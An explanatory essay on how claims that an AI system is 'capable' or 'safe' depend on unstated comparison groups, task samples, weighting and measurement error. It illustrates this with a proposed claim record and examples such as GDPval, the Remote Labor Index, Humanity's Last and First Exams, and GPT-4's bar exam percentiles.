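# Capable or safe compared with what, and for whom: making and judging claims about AI systems

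## What a claim about an AI system leaves unsaid

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests what the system can do or what harm it may cause. Developers, buyers and regulators usually pass on the results as a single sentence, such as "the model outperforms experts" or "the model is safe". Such a claim can be true for one set of tasks, group of experts or kind of user and false for another, and its wording usually does not show which one its author meant.

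Most evaluations of AI models use a benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks, or test items, that the model got right. A score of 80% means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as the score of an older model, a group of people, or random guessing.

A percentile ranks a score within a group, so the same score can have different percentiles in different groups. College Board runs the SAT, an American university admission test. Its *SAT Percentile Ranks for Males, Females and Total Group* (2011) puts a mathematics score of 500 at the 46th percentile of that year's college-bound school leavers, meaning that 46% of them scored lower. The same score was at the 40th percentile among the men and the 51st among the women. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* lets readers compare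 a score with those of students who sat the test or with a sample weighted to represent all American students in the grade, including those who would normally never sit it.

A model is also different from a system built on it. The model is the trained program that turns a prompt into text or some other output. The system is what people use, and it includes the model, its standing instructions, the databases and tools it can reach, any automatic checks, and sometimes a person who reviews the result. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats a bare model, the same model connected to a database, a complete application that validates citations, and a memo that a lawyer has reviewed as four different objects. An error rate for one is not an error rate for the others, even if all four share a product name.

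### Words that need a comparison

A man of 1.75 metres is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. Linguists call "tall" a gradable adjective, because things can be tall to a greater or lesser degree, and they call the set of things a speaker applies it against the comparison class. The idea owes much to Klein's *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives* (1980). In Klein's example, someone watching jockeys weigh in before a race remarks that Bill is tall. Nobody has mentioned Sam, a rather tall basketball player. Klein concludes that "Sam is tall" is neither true nor false in that conversation. If it were true, Bill would have to be tall by a standard that also takes in Sam, which he isn't, but it would be odd to call it false when Sam is much taller than Bill. Similarly, showing that an assistant is capable compared with junior lawyers leaves open whether it is capable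 compared with specialists.

"Capable" can also cover more than one skill, as Klein notes of "clever". Suppose cleverness consists of skill with numbers and skill with people, and Sue is better with numbers but Dick is better with people. "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is then neither true nor false unless the speakers agree on how to weigh the two skills. Similarly, if a drafting assistant works faster than a lawyer but omits more clauses, speakers must agree on how to weigh speed against completeness before they can call either one more capable.

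"Safe" works differently. English speakers accept "completely safe" but not "completely tall". Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, infer from this that the scale of safety has a top end and the scale of height does not. Frazier, Clifton and Stolterfoht report a proposal by Rotstein and Winter that the standard for "safe" is the lack of danger. Applied strictly, that standard needs no comparison class, and hardly any AI system would meet it. But people speak loosely. Kennedy and McNally point out that someone can call a very large cinema empty when a few people are in it. How much danger a speaker may overlook in calling something safe depends on the stakes and the alternatives, so the claim still involves a comparison. Marginal risk, the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline, is a formal version of that comparison.

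The word "safe" also doesn't specify who is safe, or from what. *Conceptual Blending, Form and Meaning* (Fauconnier and Turner, 2003) compares three English compounds. "Dolphin-safe" tuna comes from fishing that took measures to avoid harming dolphins. "Shark-safe" swimming protects swimmers from sharks. A "child-safe" room is free of the usual dangers to children. People use what they know of the situation to work out whether the noun before "safe" names the potential victim or the threat, because the grammar is the same in either case.

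The people to whom a claim about an AI system is addressed may not be the people who will use the system or be affected by it. For example, a hospital manager may read that a triage system is safe without ever using it, and the nurses and patients who depend on it may never see the claim.

### The claim record

One remedy is to write out what the short sentence omits. Reynolds describes any study of an AI system by five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded, and the period to which the result applies. A claim record uses the same five fields but calls the object the "system", the population the "task population", and the outcome the "measure". It adds the comparison group, which any claim of "better than" needs, and the users, because a claim that a system is safe has to specify who could be harmed.

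The task population is a rule for deciding which cases the claim covers, and the test items are a sample of those cases. "Legal tasks" is too vague an entry, because readers can't use it to decide whether a new request is covered.

A hypothetical vendor advertises, "Our assistant drafts contracts better than a lawyer." A full record of the evidence behind that claim might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the drafting assistant |
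|---|---|
| System | One named version of a language model, with a fixed prompt and a library of standard clauses; no human review |
| Task population | Requests, in English, to one law firm for a mutual non-disclosure agreement between two companies under English law |
| Conditions | One attempt per request; the same clause library for assistant and lawyers; one hour per draft for the lawyers |
| Measure | Share of drafts with no serious defect, as judged by two senior lawyers who do not know who wrote them |
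| Comparison group | Twelve solicitors at the firm, one to three years after qualifying |
| Users | Solicitors who read every draft before it goes out, and the client companies that sign the result |
| Period | Tests in September 2026; valid until the model, prompt or library changes, and for six months at most |

Suppose the assistant produced 184 sound drafts out of 200 (92%), and the solicitors produced 176 (88%) on another 200 requests drawn at random from the same log. The vendor's claim is now much smaller, because "contracts" means one kind of agreement and "a lawyer" means twelve beginners at one firm. The users field matters as much, because the evidence gives little reassurance to a shop owner who downloads a draft and signs it unread.

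### Ranking against a group or measuring against a standard

A client might accept all of this and still want to know whether 92% is good enough, which the lead over the solicitors does not establish. A norm-referenced interpretation compares a score with those of a group, as a percentile does, while a criterion-referenced interpretation compares it with a fixed standard, regardless of how others score.

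The distinction comes from education, and the testing specialist James Popham tells its history in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014). During the Second World War, the psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by ranking them against earlier trainees, which made sense because places were limited. He later worked on teaching materials so effective that nearly every student came close to full marks, which made rankings meaningless. In 1963 he proposed interpreting a score against a described body of skill or knowledge instead. If a spelling test samples a list of 250 hard words, a student who gets 90% right has mastered about 90% of the list. The same student might be at the 98th percentile or the 30th, depending on how well the others spell.

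Popham insists on two points that also apply to AI. First, the labels describe how a score is interpreted, not the test itself, since teachers can read one set of answers either way. Second, the criterion is the described domain, and a pass mark is a separate, optional decision. By that reasoning, 90% on a benchmark is a criterion-referenced result only if the benchmark's makers have described the domain that its items sample. If they haven't, the score describes performance on those particular items only.

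The two readings can pull apart in a single document. A specimen report in College Board's *Understanding Scores* (2025) shows a student, Sophie, with 620 in reading and writing, at the 60th percentile, and 500 in mathematics, at the 70th. The fixed thresholds for college readiness, which College Board sets where a student has a 75% chance of at least a C in a related first-semester course, are 480 and 530. Sophie therefore ranks higher in mathematics and falls short of the standard only there. (College Board's name for these thresholds is "benchmarks", a sense of the word that has nothing to do with AI test sets.)

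Norm-referenced results help a buyer choose between two assistants, or decide whether a new system would improve on the people now doing the work. They change whenever the comparison group changes, as happened with the bar exam percentile that OpenAI announced for GPT-4. To decide whether a system is fit for a job, the buyer needs a criterion-referenced result. If a firm will tolerate serious defects in at most 3% of its memos, it can't tell whether an assistant is good enough from the fact that it beats seven lawyers in ten, because all ten lawyers might exceed 3%. Someone still has to choose the 3% limit and defend it, since the limit can't be derived from a test result.

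In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that the meaning of "human-level" now depends on which benchmark and which sample of people an evaluator happened to use. Their method grades each test item by the demands it makes, such as reasoning or specialised knowledge, and then estimates the proportion *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The item's level is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*). With a base B of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve has level 2, and one that one person in a thousand can solve has level 3. The weak point is the estimate of *p*, because nobody has tested the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead use a language model to extrapolate from the people whom schools and researchers did test. They checked such extrapolations by predicting the results of whole samples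 from those of subgroups, and the best versions came close, but this check cannot show how accurate the estimates are for people on whom no data exist.

### How a claim can hold here and fail there

Suppose that specialists in commercial contracts, given the same requests, would produce sound drafts 97% of the time. The vendor's slogan is then true if "a lawyer" means a recent entrant and false if it means a specialist. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about the slogan because it leaves out the comparison group, and specifying that group settles the disagreement.

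A claim can be complete and true and still not cover a new case, such as when a customer asks the assistant for an employment contract or the vendor swaps in a newer model. Better wording does not help then, and someone has to test the new case or give a reason to think the difference is harmless. Reynolds traces the difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but fits equally well a contrived hypothesis that emeralds are green if first examined by a certain future date and blue otherwise. In the same way, a run of correct answers on a legal benchmark fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering legal questions when the relevant text is supplied". The two descriptions lead to different predictions only when the system has to find the current law itself.

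This has happened in the market. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucination, that is, of invented or unsupported content, on the ground that the tools retrieve documents from authoritative databases. Reynolds cites an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools alike. The vendors had taken a fact about one component and extended it to whatever the finished product might assert. (Joining several results into one argument brings a further trouble, since results with good support of their own need not combine.)

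An average that is correct for a whole population can also be badly wrong for part of it. Reynolds gives a hypothetical case in which an employment-law firm uses an assistant to draft research memos and a lawyer reviews each one. Serious defects remain after review in 1 of 200 memos on termination clauses and 18 of 200 on notice periods. If nine-tenths of the firm's requests concerned termination clauses and the rest concerned notice periods, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 9%, or 1.35%. The firm could truthfully announce a defect rate below 3%, even though the rate for clients who asked about notice periods would be 9%.

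Those figures are hypothetical, but averages also hide changes in real evaluations. Reynolds reports data from Zhang and colleagues, who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions in 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual items moved by nearly seven, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The pairings share questions and related models, so they count as one dataset, not 32 separate confirmations.

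Measurement error is the variation that remains when every field of the claim record stays the same. College Board prints a range around each SAT score to show how far it would be likely to vary if the student sat the test again "under identical conditions". The vendor's four-point lead is also subject to measurement error. With 200 drafts on each side, a simple 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +10 points, so the assistant may be no better than the solicitors. The true uncertainty is probably wider, since only twelve people wrote the solicitors' drafts. With 2,000 drafts on each side and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 2 and 6 points.

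Faulty marking is also measurement error, but a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Two senior lawyers who habitually overlook a missing clause will still overlook it in a sample of 2,000 drafts, so the marking itself has to be corrected. Neither a larger sample nor better marking would solve the vendor's other problems, such as the absence of employment contracts from a test made up only of non-disclosure agreements.

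## Choosing the tasks the claim covers

A benchmark is a sample from a task population, even if its makers never specified that population. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe making a test item as two draws. The maker first picks a question from the range of possible tasks, then picks one phrasing from the many that people might use. Makers control which questions they pick, but they usually include only one wording of each, the one they happened to write.

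### Drawing the sample

The most direct method is to draw tasks at random from real work, as the law firm in the contract-drafting example did with its own log of requests. The share of sound drafts then estimates what the firm can expect on its next requests, provided they resemble the past ones. But a random draw includes few unusual cases. If one request in ten involves an unusual clause, a sample of 200 will contain about 20 of them, and a score of 40% on 20 items has a 95% margin of error of about 21 points either way. The firm could instead draw 100 usual and 100 unusual requests, which cuts that margin to about 10 points, and then weight the two scores by each type's share of real requests. The log may also contain too few of the requests an assistant handles badly, because lawyers who noticed the problem may have stopped sending them.

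When there is no log, or the log is confidential, testers ask experts to choose or write the tasks. Experts can include the cases that matter most, even those that come up only once a year. But the resulting mix may not match daily work, especially since tasks with clear instructions and a definite end product are easier to write down than most ordinary work.

Other testers choose tasks by difficulty. A test on which every model scores 99% can't separate them, so people who want to rank strong models look for hard questions. The average score on such a test isn't a success rate for any job, because hardly any job consists only of hard cases. Some testers keep only the questions that existing models get wrong. Those questions are hard for those models, but some may be trivial for a child.

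### How weights can reverse a ranking

A tester who samples usual and unusual requests separately needs a rule for combining the scores. If s<sub>k</sub> is the score on category k and w<sub>k</sub> is the weight of that category, with all the weights adding up to 1, the overall score is

S = Σ w<sub>k</sub> s<sub>k</sub>

Suppose that model A produces sound drafts for 90% of common requests and 40% of rare ones, while model B manages 75% and 70%.

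| | Common cases | Rare cases | Overall, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Overall, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.745 | 0.725 |

A leads by more than ten points when the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, but B leads by seven and a half when they are equal. A and B tie when common cases have a weight of two-thirds, so a firm can often choose between them knowing only roughly how its requests divide.

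Weighting tasks by frequency suits a firm that wants as many sound drafts as possible, but it ignores what a bad draft costs. Suppose nine requests in ten are for common contracts, and a defect costs one unit in a common contract and ten in a rare one. A's expected cost per request is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 × 10, or 0.69. B's is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.30 × 10, or 0.525. B is now the better choice, although A still produces more sound drafts.

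A plain average is also weighted, because each category counts in proportion to the number of items the makers included. Jo and Wilson add that averaging treats every question as equally informative about the model's capability, an assumption that few evaluators state. To apply their own weights, buyers need the vendor to publish the score for each category, not just the overall score.

### Two tests of paid work

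In October 2025, two groups published tests of AI on paid work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in one test, while the best model in the other matched or beat experienced professionals on 47.6% of tasks.

The lower figure comes from Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their completed projects. Each project includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

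Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI started from economic statistics instead in *GDPval*. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American gross domestic product, and within them selected 44 mainly digital occupations with the largest wage bills. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. For the published results, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work from the model and a professional.

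| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Mostly past projects bought from freelancers | Tasks that professionals wrote from their own work |
| Size | 240 projects in 23 categories of work | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations; experts graded 220 |
| Median time for a professional | 11.5 hours | 5 hours (graded tasks) |
| Excluded | Physical work, teamwork, contact with the client, work that evaluators could not view in a web browser | Physical work, contact with other people, proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge |
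| Success | At least as good as the professional's work, and acceptable to a reasonable client | Expert grader prefers the model's work or calls a tie |
| Best result, October 2025 | Manus, 2.5% | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% |

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5's success rate was 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index and 39.0% on GDPval.

The marking probably explains little of it either. GDPval counts a model's work as a loss whenever the grader prefers the human version, even if the model's work is usable. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losses, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which version was the professional's, which could have biased them. But many of the failures Mazeika and colleagues describe were not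 matters of taste. For example, agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and floor plans that did not match the sketches supplied. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete.

The remaining difference is in the tasks. A large share of the Remote Labor Index is design, architecture, animation, video and game development, where an agent has to look at or listen to what it has made and correct it. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to do this. The few successes included reports, data collection from websites, interactive charts, logos and sound effects. GDPval's tasks lean towards documents, slides and spreadsheets, and Mazeika and colleagues describe them as tasks common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration.

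Task length also matters. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a professional under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. (METR, which measures how long a task models can complete, has also found that this length varies widely by domain.) The typical Remote Labor Index project is more than twice as long as the typical graded GDPval task. Neither paper separates the effect of length from that of the kind of work, so we can't tell from these results how much each contributes.

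Both tests measured "paid work", but that phrase is too loose for a claim record. An adequate entry for the first would be "computer-based freelance projects in 23 categories, each with a complete brief, that need no contact with the client or a team". Even that entry overstates how well the sample represents freelance work, because the freelancers chose which projects to sell and the researchers cut the initial 550 projects to fewer than half. Mazeika and colleagues checked that completion times match those of a random sample of Upwork jobs, but this does not show that the kinds of work match.

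GDPval also weights occupations implicitly. Its graded set contains five tasks for each occupation, so every occupation counts for 1/44 of the result, however many people work in it. Win rates varied widely by sector. The best models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all of them did poorly in some other sectors. An employer should therefore check the results for the relevant occupation before relying on the 47.6%.

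How projects are weighted can change which model ranks higher on the Remote Labor Index. If every project counts equally, Grok 4 leads, with 2.1% of projects completed to GPT-5's 1.7%. If projects are weighted by price, GPT-5 leads, because it earned $1,180 of a possible $143,991 and Grok 4 earned $858. Grok 4 completed about five projects and GPT-5 about four, so chance could have produced either order.

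Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen fast. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Part of that rise may come from better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the testers used stronger scaffolding with the newer models. Measuring how far the gap between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval has closed would require scores from the same model on both tests, and GDPval's 47.6% comes from an older model.

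Even a score near 100% on either test would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with practical usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues have some evidence that this helps the models. When they cut the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

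### Tests built from what models get wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam*, released in early 2025, is a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on it and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, at a time when models exceeded 90% on popular tests. The exam's makers had kept only questions that leading models failed, and the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) remarks that "the low scores were the point". The scores therefore could not show what share of all the experts' questions the models could answer. By February 2026 the best score was 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

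Selecting questions that models fail also collects faulty questions, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites an analysis by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

Keeping only the tasks that certain models fail also puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose that models X and Y each fail 100 of 1,000 tasks, and that 20 of the failures are the same. On a benchmark built from X's 100 failures, X scores 0% and Y scores 80%, although both score 90% on the full set. This effect alone can make a new model look like a great advance over the old ones.

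*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of easy questions built using model failures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote new questions that each target a single skill, such as counting objects or following a strict formatting rule. Reviewers kept a question only if it was simple to explain, if people could solve it without special knowledge, and if a model's failure on it would look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. The team used these seed questions to build 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all.

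That filter is much weaker than it sounds. Five models tried each question four times, and one wrong answer out of the 20 was enough for the question to pass. If every answer had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, a question would still pass 64% of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). So it isn't surprising that, of the 18 models Kelly and colleagues tested on the finished test, the top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try.

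The main measure is stricter, requiring a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and across the related questions in a family. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of the drop comes from compounding, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only about 89% of the time (0.97<sup>4</sup>). But a model that always failed on the same 3% of families and never on the rest would have scored 97% on both measures. The top five models solved every family at least once in four tries, so their errors were lapses on tasks they could do.

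One objection to such a test is that it understates ability. Its questions were chosen because a model had failed them and the failure looked absurd, so an error rate of 2% to 4% here is probably higher than the rate on easy questions in general. The result also depends on the mix of questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with images and 228 with text only, and visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The error rate should therefore be different for someone who never sends a model pictures.

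Kelly and colleagues reply that the test is meant to measure the floor of a model's performance, while most benchmarks measure the ceiling. An airline that lets a model rebook passengers with nobody checking needs to know whether the model will fail at something simple, and a high average on hard problems doesn't show that. The reply is good for claims about dependability. If a model sometimes miscounts four mugs, then "it can be trusted with any simple question" is false, however the testers found that question. But the score isn't a failure rate for everyday use, which would have to be measured on a random sample of everyday questions. The model's true floor may also be lower than the test shows, because the test can include only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed. Google has offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find more.

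### Separating what a model can answer from what it answers reliably

Testers can also measure consistency on an ordinary benchmark, without searching for failures, by varying the wording of its questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues did this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (October 2026). They had one model reword each question in several ways and had other models check that the meaning was unchanged. Human annotators agreed with those checks on about 97% to 98% of the question pairs they reviewed.

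Faghih and colleagues define a question's accessibility as the probability *a* that a model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen equivalent wording. A model's accessibility profile is the distribution of these probabilities over all the questions in a benchmark. They summarize the profile with two averages over the questions. Access@k averages the chance that at least one answer is right when someone asks a question in *k* different wordings, which is 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Reliable@k averages the chance that all *k* answers are right, which is *a*<sup>*k*</sup>.

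Models with the same average accuracy can have very different gaps between Access@5 and Reliable@5, as an extreme example shows. Suppose one model always answers half the questions correctly, however they are worded, and always gets the other half wrong. A second model has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly each time, whatever the question or wording. Both average 50%. With five wordings per question, the first model scores 50% on both measures, while the second scores about 97% on Access@5 and 3% on Reliable@5.

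Real models differ less, but the pattern is common. Faghih and colleagues tested more than twenty models on six benchmarks and found 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility was within two points of each other. In 53% of those pairs, one model led on Access@5 and the other on Reliable@5. Most of these reversals were small, and both gaps exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was between two versions of Meta's Llama on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but the older version was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

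Some of this variation could be chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. To check, Faghih and colleagues compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers from the model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 17.2% when it changed. Changing the wording affected correctness more than repeating the prompt did in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark they tested. A test that repeats one prompt five times will therefore tend to overstate how dependable a model is for people who phrase things in their own way.

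However, a model wrote the rewordings, and they may not match how real users write. Many of the tested models were also small or several years old, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the strongest models of late 2026.

Which measure a claim should use depends on what happens to a wrong answer. A programmer who can run a suite of tests on each attempt loses little by asking again, so the relevant measure is Access@k. Retrying doesn't help someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as the shop owner who signs a contract unread, so for them only Reliable@k matters. Measuring both need not take more answers than a normal test. Faghih and colleagues asked half the questions in two wordings each, which takes as many answers as a conventional run. On every benchmark but the smallest, this estimated average accessibility about as precisely as a conventional run estimates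 accuracy.

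## Choosing the people to compare a model with

The vendor of the contract-drafting assistant compared it with twelve recently qualified solicitors, and a different group could have reversed the result. An evaluator comparing a model with people has to decide whom to test, or whose existing results to use, and whether to compare the model with the group's average or its best members.

### One exam score, four percentiles

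In March 2023 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 out of 200 for the multiple-choice questions and 140 out of 200 for the essays. The exam's organisers do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the top 10% figure.

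Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, took the score as given and estimated where it would fall in four groups of people.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers, national estimate | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
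| First-time test takers who passed, national estimate | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The February row, which matches OpenAI's figure, comes from a chart of results in Illinois. Unlike other states, Illinois used to publish percentiles for its own, similar exam. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they again tend to score lower than first-time candidates. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. In February 2023, 35% of repeaters there passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The middle score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

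July test takers include repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated the scores of first-time takers alone. No list of those scores is public. Martínez assumed that they follow a bell curve around the national first-time average of 287.6, and worked out the spread from the pass rate in New York. On that curve, 62% of first-time takers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of every 100 first-time takers, 69 therefore pass, and GPT-4 beats 62 − 31 = 31 of those 69, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, but the tables give the 45th.)

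All four percentiles can be right, but people who read that GPT-4 was in the top 10% probably did not picture a group made up largely of people who had already failed. The last row is the relevant one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and there it is slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom on the essays, which Martínez considers closer to a lawyer's daily work. Even the last row covers only new lawyers on the day of their exam, not lawyers with twenty years of practice.

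Martínez also questioned the essay marks. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, who ran the simulated exam, had marked the essays themselves. They were lawyers but had no reported training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guide. In their 2023 paper, before Martínez's critique, they had accepted that such marking varies, but argued that the sample answers and several reviewers made it unlikely that an error would be large enough to change a pass into a fail.

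Martínez largely agrees with them that GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so its essay marks would have to be much too high for it to have actually failed. The percentiles are much more sensitive to those marks. With nine fewer points for its essays, GPT-4 would have fallen from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July test takers on the essay half of the exam.

### Matching the group to the question

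Evaluators usually choose among five kinds of comparison group. The table applies them to the drafting assistant, which produced sound drafts 92% of the time. All the figures are hypothetical, and those for the solicitors and specialists come from the earlier example.

| Comparison group | In the drafting example | Sound drafts | What the comparison helps to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adults | Adults with no legal training | 15% | Whether the skill is rare |
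| Trained non-specialists | Law graduates who have never practised | 70% | Whether the model could help people with some training do work beyond it |
| Working professionals | Solicitors one to three years after qualifying | 88% | Whether the model matches the people who normally do this work |
| The best in the world | Leading specialists in commercial contracts | 97% | Whether the model goes beyond what any person can do |
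| Whoever would otherwise do the job | A shop owner filling in a free template | 60% | Whether using the model would improve on what happens now |

The general adult population is a sensible comparison group for skills that nearly everyone has, such as counting the mugs in a picture, but it sets a very low bar for professional work. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its assistant drafts contracts better than 99% of people, and a client would learn almost nothing from that claim.

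"Working professionals" is still a loose description. The professionals who wrote tasks for OpenAI's GDPval had 14 years of experience on average, while the vendor's solicitors had at most three years. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who report an "expert" baseline to give the experts' field and their education or experience. It also asks them to state how many people took part and how they recruited them, for example whether all the experts came from one research group.

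A claim that a model is superhuman calls for comparing it with the best people in the world at the task. Few of them have time to sit tests, so evaluators usually settle for the best of a handful of available experts.

A buyer usually needs a comparison with the last group in the table, which varies from buyer to buyer. For the law firm, that group is its own solicitors, and for a maker of driverless cars, it is human drivers. The shop owner can't afford a specialist, so the specialists' 97% is irrelevant to whether the owner should use the assistant. Sometimes the alternative is that nobody does the job. Increasingly, the alternative is a person who already uses another AI tool, and a test of unaided people doesn't show how well that person would do.

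### Two proposals for a standard human sample

Broad claims such as "human-level reasoning" are not about a particular job, so there is no obvious group of people who would otherwise do the work. In 2026, two teams proposed different standard groups for such claims.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan from Google DeepMind for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. For each faculty, evaluators would give the same tasks to the AI system and to a large sample of people, then report the percentage of those people the system outperforms.

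The sample would be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of an American high-school degree. Burnell and colleagues want a wide sample to capture the range of human ability. They limit it to educated adults because they want to predict how systems will perform in real-world situations, which require knowledge and abilities that people usually develop by adulthood and through schooling. They do not specify whether the sample should represent one country or the whole world. If schooling raises scores on these tasks, a system at the median of this sample would be above the median of all adults.

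Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. That holds for each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be (0.5<sup>10</sup>). People who do well on one faculty tend to do well on others, so the actual share would be higher, but still well under half. Even if a system were at the 99th percentile on every faculty, many people could beat it on at least one. With unrelated faculties, nearly 10% of the sample would (1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>).

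Romero and colleagues rate a test item by the proportion *p* of people who can solve it, and they take the whole world population as their group. With base-10 logarithms, an item that 3% of people solve is at level −log<sub>10</sub>(0.03), or 1.52. If the evaluator had used a group in which 30% solve it, such as university students, the same item would be at level 0.52. A tenfold difference in success rates always moves an item by one level, so a model that can just solve this item could be at level 1.52 or 0.52, depending on the group.

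The world's population includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that including them may make "human level" easier for an AI system to reach than if the sample were healthy, educated people. They reply that the choice of population matters little once it has fixed the scale, just as the original choice of the metre matters little to someone measuring a table. An evaluator can then place any narrower group on the scale, such as educated teenagers, and compare a model with them. This reply works if everyone reads the levels as units of measurement, but it doesn't help a reader who sees "above human level" in a headline and thinks of a competent adult.

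### Estimating the results of people nobody tested

Most samples in psychology are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). Romero and colleagues complain that AI researchers often settle for even narrower groups, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. A large sample doesn't solve the problem. One of their own sources, a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, has results from nearly 97,000 people in 199 countries, but about three-quarters of those people were in the United States and most were students.

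Romero and colleagues extrapolate from such samples to the whole world by giving a language model a description of the people who took the test, the question and the percentage who answered it correctly. For example, 19% of students solved a problem about walking speed from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Romero and colleagues ask the model what percentage of the world's population would solve it under similar conditions, allowing for differences in age, health and access to education, and for what people forget after leaving school. They used five models and 27 wordings of the prompt.

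In their subgroup check, they gave the models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the students of one country, and asked for the rate of everyone who took the test. They also recorded how close the subgroup's unadjusted rate was to the overall rate. The table gives the results for ICAR and for TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
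|---|---|---|
| Average error, language models | 3.0 to 4.3 points | 12.1 to 16.4 points |
| Average error, no adjustment | 6.8 points | 12.9 points |
| Correlation with true rates, language models | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with true rates, no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

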